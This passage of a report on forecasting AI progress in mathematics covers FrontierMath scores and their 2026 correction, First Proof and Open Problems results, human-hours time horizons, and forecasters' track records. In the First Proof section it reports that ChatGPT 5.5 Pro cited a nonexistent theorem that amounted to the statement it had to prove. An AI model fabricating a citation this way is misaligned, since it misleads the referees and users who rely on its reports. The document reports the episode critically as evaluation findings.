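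However, a correct answer is weaker evidence of research ability than it looks. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, accepted the models' solutions but noted that both relied on numerical shortcuts. Other problem writers were more impressed. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem written by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which it also solved.

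GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026, solving 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. On 12 September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. Tier 4 can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Astra still had much room to improve on harder problems, scoring 3% on 68 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, had chosen partly for their difficulty.

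Competition problems had shown the same pattern a year earlier. Epoch AI sorted problems from three 2025 contests by difficulty, from 2 to 9. Public models scored over 95% at levels 2 to 5, and GPT-5 scored 69% at level 6, where it solved every problem at least once in four tries. No model had solved a level 9 problem, although the data included only two and Epoch AI tested one more. An average over all the levels would have shown steady improvement even though models still scored zero at level 9.

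### The correction of June 2026

Part of the rise from 38% in March to 88% in June came from a change to the test. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. In Tiers 1–3 it corrected 123 problems and removed 5. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43, 41 of them private. Epoch AI says the errors were small but critical, and that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar.

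Errors in an answer key limit the highest possible score. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were private and none could earn a mark, a perfect model would have scored 29 out of 48, or 60%, on the old version. The trend calculated earlier headed towards 100%, a score that may have been impossible on that version.

Removing and correcting faulty problems could raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38%, or 18 of the 48 old problems, to as much as 73%. If it had failed all seven removed problems, removing them would raise its score to 18 out of 41, or 44%. If it could also solve all twelve corrected problems, it would reach the maximum of 30 out of 41. A middle estimate of 62%, or 18 out of 29, assumes that it had solved none of the faulty problems and would do as well on the corrected ones as on the 29 that were sound from the start.

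The same adjustment raises GPT-5 Pro's October score from 13% to 21%. The table below extends the original and adjusted trends in log-odds and compares them with scores on the corrected test. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model and date | Old scores extended | Adjusted scores extended | Score on new version |
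|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 49% | 75% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | 62% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 78% | 94% | 98% |

The adjusted trend implies little or no acceleration in progress. Someone who extended the old scores would have expected 88% in November 2026, five months after Fable 5 reached it, and 98% in spring 2027, and might have concluded that progress had sped up sharply.

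The close match is partly luck, since both trends rest on just two scores and mix test dates with release dates. The assumption that models received no marks on faulty problems is also too strong. In Tiers 1–3, it would raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 50% to about 90%, above the 87% of Fable 5, which led the corrected ranking. Models must therefore have received marks on some faulty problems there, perhaps because the error didn't change the answer. If that also happened in Tier 4, faster progress explains more of the jump than the correction suggests.

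A forecaster should not fit one trend line to scores from both versions of the benchmark. The safest approach is to use only Epoch AI's scores on the new version, although this makes the series much shorter.

### How much repeated attempts add

In October 2025, while the best single-run score on Tiers 1–3 was 29%, Epoch AI asked how many of the problems were within reach of models that already existed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems. It counts a problem as solved if any of the runs got it right:

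| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts added about one point less than the doubling before. Some earlier evidence had suggested that every doubling adds the same number of points, in which case enough attempts would eventually solve every problem. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, going to 64 runs would add half a point and further runs almost nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would stay below 50%.

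As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each 100 more times. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. This rules out a large stock of problems that GPT-5 solves once in a hundred tries, but not rarer successes. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve such a problem about once in 1,024 attempts. Even if all ten problems were like this, there would be a 38% chance of no success in 1,000 tries.

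Epoch AI then pooled the GPT-5 runs with all its other results, which brought the total to 165 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other model had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that running all the models many more times would add about 7 percentage points from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together and 6 from the others, for a ceiling of 70%. It assumed that another 10% of the problems were faulty, which left 20% that were probably beyond the models of the time.

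The June 2026 audit makes that last step doubtful. It found errors in about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, not 10%. Many of the 125 problems that no model had solved may have been unsolvable as marked, possibly including some of the ten that GPT-5 failed 132 times. The shrinking gains may therefore reflect the limits of both the test and GPT-5.

The ceiling applied only to models available in October 2025. Epoch AI expected later models to exceed it and projected that one would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in March, still below the 57% of problems that earlier models had collectively solved. Fable 5 scored 87% in June, well above the ceiling, though on the corrected problems.

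The study also suggested that later gains reflect greater reliability if new models mostly solve problems that some earlier model had already solved once, and new abilities if they solve problems that no model had solved before.

Of the 15 Tier 4 problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, 11 had been solved before and 4 had not. Of the 18 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in March, only one had not been solved before. Most of the record scores that winter came from more reliably solving problems that had already been solved, and the share of problems ever solved gave an early indication of these scores. That share was 19% in October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro matched it in a single run later that year. In January it was 35%, just below GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% in March.

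The indicator then stopped working. In March 2026, models had collectively solved only 20 of the 48 problems, or 42%, but by June Fable 5 alone scored 88%. Nineteen of the problems were faulty, but even if all 20 solved problems were among the 29 sound ones, they would make up only 69% of those. So unless Fable 5's score came largely from the corrected problems, it solved some that no model had solved three months earlier.

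## Tests on unpublished and unsolved problems, and human hours as a measure of difficulty

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved almost every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, so measuring further progress required harder problems. Two projects supply them. First Proof uses lemmas that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions that nobody has answered. Neither has run long enough to give a doubling time. But First Proof's contributors describe how hard their problems were, often in hours or weeks, which allows a rough check of whether problems that take people longer are also harder for AI, as time horizons assume.

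### First Proof

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. The organisers posted ten questions, kept their own proofs encrypted for about a week and let anyone try. They didn't enforce any rules on human help or grade the answers. In their own trials, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI entered a model that was still in training. The company first thought five of the model's proofs were probably correct, then six, but mathematicians soon saw possible gaps in at least one of the six. For some problems, the company used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*.

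According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much the AI had done alone. So the two correct proofs and the six probable ones came from different procedures, and the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure progress.

The organisers ran the tests for the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors had first tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models had solved none. Each competing system then received all ten problems and had 24 hours to write its proofs, with one attempt and no human help.

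Thirty specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least two of them read each proof, and the editors then gave it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee trusted a mathematician in the field to fix it without a further check.

The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and check their work. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich, passed on six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA passed on five each, and Princeton's Momus, which was affected by timeouts, passed on one. ProofCouncil might have passed on a seventh, but a technical fault stopped it from answering problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved flawlessly. This is probably why Scientific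 American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven".

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system received a pass. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people involved in the UCLA harness, points out that this isn't a 70% score for any single system.

The failures were often hard to spot. Referees found that the AI proofs tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model had to prove.

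The organisers tested five systems on a third batch in early October 2026, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer, and a wrong proof could lose marks. A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) is the source for the base models listed in the table.

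| System | Base models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Together, the systems solved all ten problems. Anthropic's Siege declined to answer five. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025.

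First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each gained two problems between June and October. ProofCouncil's figure counts problem 6 as solved in June; by the published verdicts, it gained three. The harness can matter more than the four months between batches. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems alone, while ProofCouncil, a harness that relied on it, solved nine and another such harness solved four. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's.

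### Comparing the grades with the authors' times

Before the tests, the contributors to the second batch described in writing how difficult their problems were. Six gave a duration that converts fairly easily to working hours, at 40 hours a week. The table compares these durations with the results. It also shows the success rate that METR's logistic curve would predict, using its average steepness of 0.6 and assuming a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

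| Problem | Contributors' estimate | Approximate hours | Predicted success | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | 3–4 hours | 4 | 77% | 4 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | a third of two weeks' work | 27 | 39% | 0 of 4 |
| 1, computability | several days | 32 | 35% | 3 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 100 | 17% | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random differential equations | 4–5 weeks | 180 | 11% | 1 of 4 |
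| 6, lattices | 4–5 months | 750 | 3% | 2 of 3 |

The curve predicted about 7 passes in 23 attempts, reasonably close to the actual 10, but it poorly predicted which problems the systems would solve. Guth's geometry problem took him about 27 hours, and none of the four systems solved it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy's lattice problem took nearly five doublings more human time, yet two of the three systems that answered it wrote essentially flawless proofs. At a four-month doubling time, a forecaster would have expected models to solve the lattice problem about 19 months after the geometry problem.

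Six problems are too few to show that human time doesn't predict whether an AI system will succeed. The attempts also weren't independent, since three of the four systems relied on GPT-5.5 Pro. Abouzaid and colleagues had asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight, so the sample lacks routine problems, on which human time might predict success better.

Some of the mismatch comes from what people count as time spent on a problem. Greene and McCoy spent months on a larger conjecture, working on it in the summer of 2020 and again for a few weeks in 2023, while the models were given the exact statement to prove. In the first batch's paper, Abouzaid and colleagues say that identifying such lemmas as crucial steps takes significant effort, so an estimate that includes this work overstates the length of the model's task.

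Prior knowledge can change a problem's length in human hours even more. Problem 2 is a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had already proved. He thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. He had spent about four years on the original, off and on. If "fairly quickly" means 40 hours and the four years count as 8,000 hours of full-time work, the two estimates are 7.6 doublings apart, or two and a half years at a four-month doubling time. Three systems passed, all by adapting Schwartz's proof, so the shorter estimate applies to them.

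The contributors to problem 8 predicted AI performance directly, giving a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it. None of the four passed, though the referees thought an expert could complete the UCLA harness's proof with substantial effort.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 open problems in early 2026. Mathematicians contributed questions from their own research that they want solved, and estimated how many people had seriously tried each one. Their estimates ranged from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100.

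The contributors also rated how much a solution would matter, on a scale of four tiers:

| Tier | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Construct graphs that improve a bound in Ramsey theory, which studies when patterns become unavoidable |
| Solid result | Construct certain algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial whose symmetries form the group $M_{23}$ |
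| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

A program has to be able to check each answer, which excludes questions that call mainly for a new theory. Checking is easiest if the answer is a single object such as a polynomial. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the AI submits an algorithm, and Epoch AI runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Epoch AI would have preferred a random sample of all unsolved problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) comes closer to that with OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures stated by human mathematicians.

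Some of the problems may have no solution in the form requested. Epoch AI aimed for problems that the contributor thought at least 80% likely to be solvable, though many contributors were very unsure of their estimates. If the chance was exactly 80% for each, a perfect system would solve about 11 of the 14 on average.

As far as Epoch AI knew, nobody had solved any of the 14 problems at launch. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier versions with known answers, but they showed little promise on the real problems, and sometimes recognised that a problem was open and gave up. A team working with AI solved the $M_{23}$ problem in August 2026. That problem is in the second-highest tier, so AI had helped with a major advance within the year.

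Epoch AI hopes the set will act as a "denominator" for AI's successes, because companies announce the problems their models solve, but readers seldom learn how many others the models tried.

### Why the results don't give a doubling time

The closest thing to a trend in First Proof is the record of OpenAI's models without a harness, which passed on 5 of 10 problems in June and 7 of 10 in October. The odds of success rose from 1 to 2.33 in about 126 days, a doubling every 103 days. But the standard error of the change in log-odds is

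$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{3}} \approx 0.94$$

while the change itself is only 0.85. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.99 to 2.68. At the upper end, the odds double every 33 days, and at the lower end the models are getting worse.

Even with 100 problems in each batch and the same success rates, the interval would allow a doubling time of two to eleven months. Batches that large would also be very hard to produce because suitable questions are scarce.

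The two batches also used different problems. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling them because the scoring changed as well. If the October problems were harder, as the higher page limit suggests, the scores understate the models' improvement. Running GPT-5.5 Pro on the October problems would show how much of the difference in scores came from the models.

Williamson thinks First Proof probably gives research mathematicians the most comprehensive picture of AI's abilities, but says it hasn't run long enough for meaningful extrapolation. He wrote this before the third batch's results came out, but one more batch doesn't help much. A fourth is due in January 2027. ProofCouncil has already scored nine out of ten, so the organisers may need harder problems, which would make the scores even less comparable.

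Open Problems can't produce a conventional score, because Epoch AI removes each problem once somebody solves it and later models could look up the answer. It produces only a list of solution dates, which depend partly on who chose to work on each problem and how much computing power they used.

In principle, a forecaster could combine those dates with the contributors' guesses about human time. Each guess is how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. The guesses range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. One week and ten years are nine doublings apart, so at a four-month doubling time, models should solve the problems over about three years, starting with the quickest. However, the contributors generally told Epoch AI that their guesses were "quite possibly, no better than noise".

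### The argument for human hours

Williamson begins his case for using human time by noting that people understand little about why models perform well. Scaling laws reliably relate a model's size and training to its errors in predicting text, but they don't show which questions it will be able to answer. He thinks that, without a theory, the best guide is performance on benchmarks that correlate with mathematical ability. He chose human time because research is slow and sometimes gives a mathematician no clear feedback on whether they are going in the right direction.

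Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI uses a similar scale, which he calls "AGI time". According to The Decoder, he said on OpenAI's podcast that two years earlier models could simulate a student's thinking for minutes, and that they could now do so for days or even a week. The next targets were weeks and months. If "minutes" means ten minutes and a week means 40 hours, the time doubled about eight times in two years, or once every three months. If it instead rose from 30 minutes to two eight-hour days, it doubled five times, or about once every five months. Both rates are close to METR's recent figures, but Bubeck was describing an impression and gave no measurements.

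He also gave a reason why length should matter. A proof may need hours or years of consistent reasoning, and one mistake can destroy it. Suppose a model has a constant chance $\lambda$ of making a fatal mistake for each hour of reasoning. Its chance of completing a proof of length $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to 50% at

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Halving the error rate doubles this length, so a steady fall in the error rate could produce the exponential growth that METR observed. The argument is strongest if the hours measure the reasoning in the finished proof. Mathematicians spend much of their time on approaches they later abandon, and a model that goes straight to the right approach doesn't risk making errors on the others.

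### Daniel Litt's objections

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, warned against reading too much into the olympiad gold medals of July 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he noted that contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. He listed other obstacles, including long context (keeping track of a lot of earlier material), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

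Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is 9.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. A four-month doubling time would cover that gap in just over three years, so the difference in timescale isn't in itself an objection to extrapolation. Longer tasks also demand more context, planning and consistency, and a time horizon should partly capture these difficulties. Unclear rewards and missing training data are more serious problems for the method, because tasks of any length can have or lack them.

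In a later interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that human solving time was not a great way to think about difficulty. Professional mathematicians would take longer than the best contestants on many olympiad problems, because they experiment more and aren't trying to finish quickly. Contest problems also draw on a limited set of techniques, while in research nobody knows in advance which techniques will help.

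Yet Litt also said that the biggest obstacle to AI doing high-quality research, as in other jobs, was its inability to do tasks that take a person six months. He wouldn't be surprised if models began doing high-quality mathematics once they could handle software projects of that length. Applying METR's trend to mathematics relies on a similar assumption. His objection seems stronger against using hours to rank particular problems than against using them as a rough guide to overall progress.

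#### Uneven abilities

Litt suggests thinking of a model as one mathematician who is very good at some problems and bad at others. At the time, he found models much stronger at inequalities and combinatorics than at algebraic geometry, where they mostly searched the literature and added a step or two. He expected that models might still be uneven years later, even if they could prove important theorems. If so, measuring progress in mathematics would require several time horizons, and a model could pass the 2,000-hour mark in one field while failing at problems in another that take a specialist a few days.

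Part of the unevenness comes from what models know. A person may spend weeks discovering that they need an intermediate result and proving it. A model that has absorbed the literature may already know the result, so those weeks are a poor measure of how hard the problem will be for it. Knowledge can make a similar difference between people. The computability problem in First Proof's second batch took its authors several days, but a referee thought that someone who knew two particular lines of work could solve it in a few hours.

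Evidence from FrontierMath supports part of Litt's case. Its authors rate each problem for background, execution and creativity, where execution means roughly how long and fiddly the solution is. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Litt that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems rated high for background and execution, but that the creativity rating made no difference. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. The hours people spend carrying out a long argument may therefore predict difficulty for AI better than the hours they spend waiting for an idea.

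Time also lets mathematicians get used to new objects. Litt calls this making friends with them, and thought that models couldn't do it without further training. First Proof has since provided a small counterexample, a topology problem that all four systems solved. Sucharit Sarkar, who wrote the problem, said the challenge was understanding a newly defined object. But the human authors had needed only a few hours to solve it, so it doesn't show that a model could develop a feel for a new theory over months.

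Extra time may not help a model as it helps a person. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes trials on open problems, most of them from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. The system often kept trying to patch one flaw without getting closer to a full proof, where a person might put the problem aside and return with a different approach. The developers suggest running several lines of attack in parallel, though this would cost much more.

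METR's own warnings are consistent with much of this. It found that contractors took longer than maintainers to fix the same code, by a factor equal to 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. Human hours are even harder to establish for open problems, because no one has solved them, whereas people had completed METR's tasks.

### How long is an open problem?

Take the 1980 Erdős problem that Aletheia solved and that closely resembled an olympiad selection question. A forecaster could count only the 1.5 hours that a contestant has for a problem. At the other extreme, they could count the 45 years it stayed open as full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year, which gives 90,000 hours. The two lengths are

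$$\log_2\frac{90{,}000}{1.5} \approx 15.9$$

doublings apart. The table starts from o3's horizon of about 1.5 hours in April 2025 and assumes a doubling every four months. Its middle row imagines that ten people each gave the problem one eight-hour day.

| What counts as the problem's length | Hours | Doublings needed | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One olympiad problem | 1.5 | 0 | April 2025 |
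| A day each from ten people | 80 | 5.7 | March 2027 |
| Full-time work since 1980 | 90,000 | 15.9 | summer 2030 |

The same trend gives dates more than five years apart, or more than nine years apart if the doubling time is seven months. Aletheia's solution came within about a year of the first date, which makes sense if the problem was easy and few people had tried it.

Litt thinks most problems remain unsolved partly because they get too little attention. In specialised areas, perhaps ten people know what the words in a problem mean. He pointed out that the 1996 paper behind a harder, still unsolved version of Erdős problem 124 had only 14 citations, many of them probably for other questions in the paper. But he also saw evidence that there aren't many easy unsolved problems, because well-known conjectures rarely turn out to have very short proofs.

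Even when someone has worked seriously on a problem, the hours are hard to count. Litt came across one problem in 2016, made little progress, kept it in mind and solved it in 2024. Eight years of full-time work would be 16,000 hours, but an hour a week would be only about 400. These estimates differ by 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at a four-month doubling time. The solution also relied on a result that someone else proved only in 2023, which a model starting in 2024 would have had from the beginning.

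A forecaster can estimate the difficulty of an open problem only from the hours people have spent failing to solve it. If 50 specialists have each worked on it for months, those hours are reasonable evidence that it would take a long time to solve. If hardly anyone has tried, the total is close to zero whether the problem would take an afternoon or a century.

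## What forecasters, markets and mathematicians predicted

Many forecasters gave a date or a probability without estimating how many hours an open problem would take. Some of them looked at a trend first, and a few staked money or reputation on their forecasts.

### MATH scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 by predicting the best MATH score on 30 June of each of the next four years. The record at the time was 6.9%. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the record by then was 50.3%.

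Google published the 50.3%, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been a little too high instead of far too low. The worse mistake was that the forecasters had given a jump almost no probability. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, but Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which had no such limit. Samotsvety was predicting the score in 2026, and even for that year 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

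Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. He also asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's olympiad result, to predict the score for July 2025. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes Wei recalling that he predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% in September 2024.

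A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested that a better starting point was how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the record score for the following June. The actual record, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so his median was slightly too high (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The crowd on Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts, had expected slightly more progress than he did. The question did not allow calculators. Soon after it closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, and his median would have been too low against that score.

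### Olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, looked for a concrete prediction they disagreed about and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, reproduces the exchange.

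In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% and worked out how much credit each of them would earn. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain the first amount below, and otherwise Christiano would gain the second:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. The smaller amount would mean trusting Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano later softened this because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

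Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky earned his bit, although he too had stopped well short of calling gold likely. Christiano did better with his forecast for the contest's hardest problem. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve it by 2025, and neither model solved problem 6 that year.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also wrote that he had first thought in 2021 that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, without any new AI results, because he read old problems, checked the medal cut-offs and realized he had overestimated how hard the contest was. He had also expected any gold to come from a more traditional theorem prover in a lucky year, but both winning systems were language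 models.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. The table combines their olympiad forecasts, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, with market prices. The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

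| Date | Forecaster | Chance of AI gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| early 2022 | Christiano | 8% |
| early 2022 | Yudkowsky | over 16% |
| early 2022 | Manifold traders | 58%, then 40% after one trader's bets |
| 2022 | superforecasters | 2.3% |
| 2022 | domain experts | 8.6% |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold traders | 45% |
| shortly before the result | other prediction markets | under 20% |

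All but one of these figures are below 50%. Differences in the rules partly explain the range in July 2025, since The Decoder notes that the markets under 20% had slightly stricter criteria. The original IMO Grand Challenge, for example, required the AI to be open source before the contest began, and neither winning model was.

The superforecasters were the furthest off, and they had also been slow to notice progress on MATH. In their first-round forecasts for 2024, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, at about the time Google published Minerva's score of 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time to update their forecasts. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

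Still, Epoch AI's analysis suggests that the medal depended partly on luck in which problems were chosen. Both models scored exactly the 35 points they needed, so if one of the five problems they solved had been harder, they could have fallen short, as the superforecasters expected.

### FrontierMath

AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score was 40%, and the best score by a model was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

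This near-perfect median pools forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3's score. The earlier forecasts had a median about 30% below the final score, and the later ones had a median about 10% above it. The forecasters' ranges were reasonable, though. They could give an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 76.5% of those intervals did.

Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, gave a median forecast that models would score 25% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. OpenAI reported about that score for o3 in December 2024, a year earlier than he predicted. But o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests, where no model reached 25% until GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. His forecast was too low by either set of results, but it was only about four months late by Epoch AI's.

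Some forecasters who had seen o3's jump expected another. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50% and a 12% chance to the correct range. Epoch AI's reviewer had also expected the score to pass 50% clearly, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems might have scored 75%. The reviewer later decided that these levels don't separate what AI can solve from what it can't, partly because models can guess some answers from an informal argument.

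AI models also missed an even more ambitious target, so Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as "No".

#### Tier 4

The first Tier 4 forecast was about right. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%. Only 11 people traded in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and they gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be 10–20%. It was 19%, or nine problems out of 48. One more solved problem would have moved it into the next range, which traders had given a 28% chance.

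Forecasts for 2026 were too low. AI Digest ran another survey, introduced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and Manifold opened markets on the same questions. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 57% chance of a final score between 60% and 80%, and only a 4% chance of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September. In a June copy of Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, traders gave a 98.9% chance of a score of at least 80%.

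Part of this error came from flaws in the test itself. One trader had noted that all models together had solved 20 of the 48 problems, which seemed a sensible reason for caution. Epoch AI then corrected the test in June, which raised all the scores. The market's rules allow for an updated version of similar difficulty, so its traders had unknowingly also been betting on how accurate the answer key was.

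### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes Planned Obsolescence, made her 2025 forecasts a week before the o3 announcement. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath. She published a new set of forecasts on 14 January 2026 and has since checked many of them, including those she did badly on.

Her best-known forecast was the one for software described earlier, with a median year-end time horizon of 24 hours. She recalls in Planned Obsolescence that her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. By early March she was guessing 100 hours or more, at least two and a half times her 80th percentile.

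She based the new guess mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She thought it implausible that after ten more months of progress, AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models well, so the year may end without a figure for how far off she was, though the direction of her error seems clear.

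Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, and about a 20% chance of doing a second mathematical task by the end of that year. She reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that several AI systems earned a perfect 42 points at the olympiad in July, which required solving the hardest problem.

Cotra had forecast that AI was unlikely to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By mid-August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra announced that her forecast had been wrong. Readers objected that AI couldn't explain the results well enough to write the papers. She then called the outcome ambiguous but the forecast "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly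 been thinking about the mathematics itself.

She had also expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, and Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June. In August she judged that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions. Progress across all her categories was 30–50% faster than she had expected, but some tasks had hardly moved. AI was still nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had also given about a 20% chance.

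### Papers in top journals

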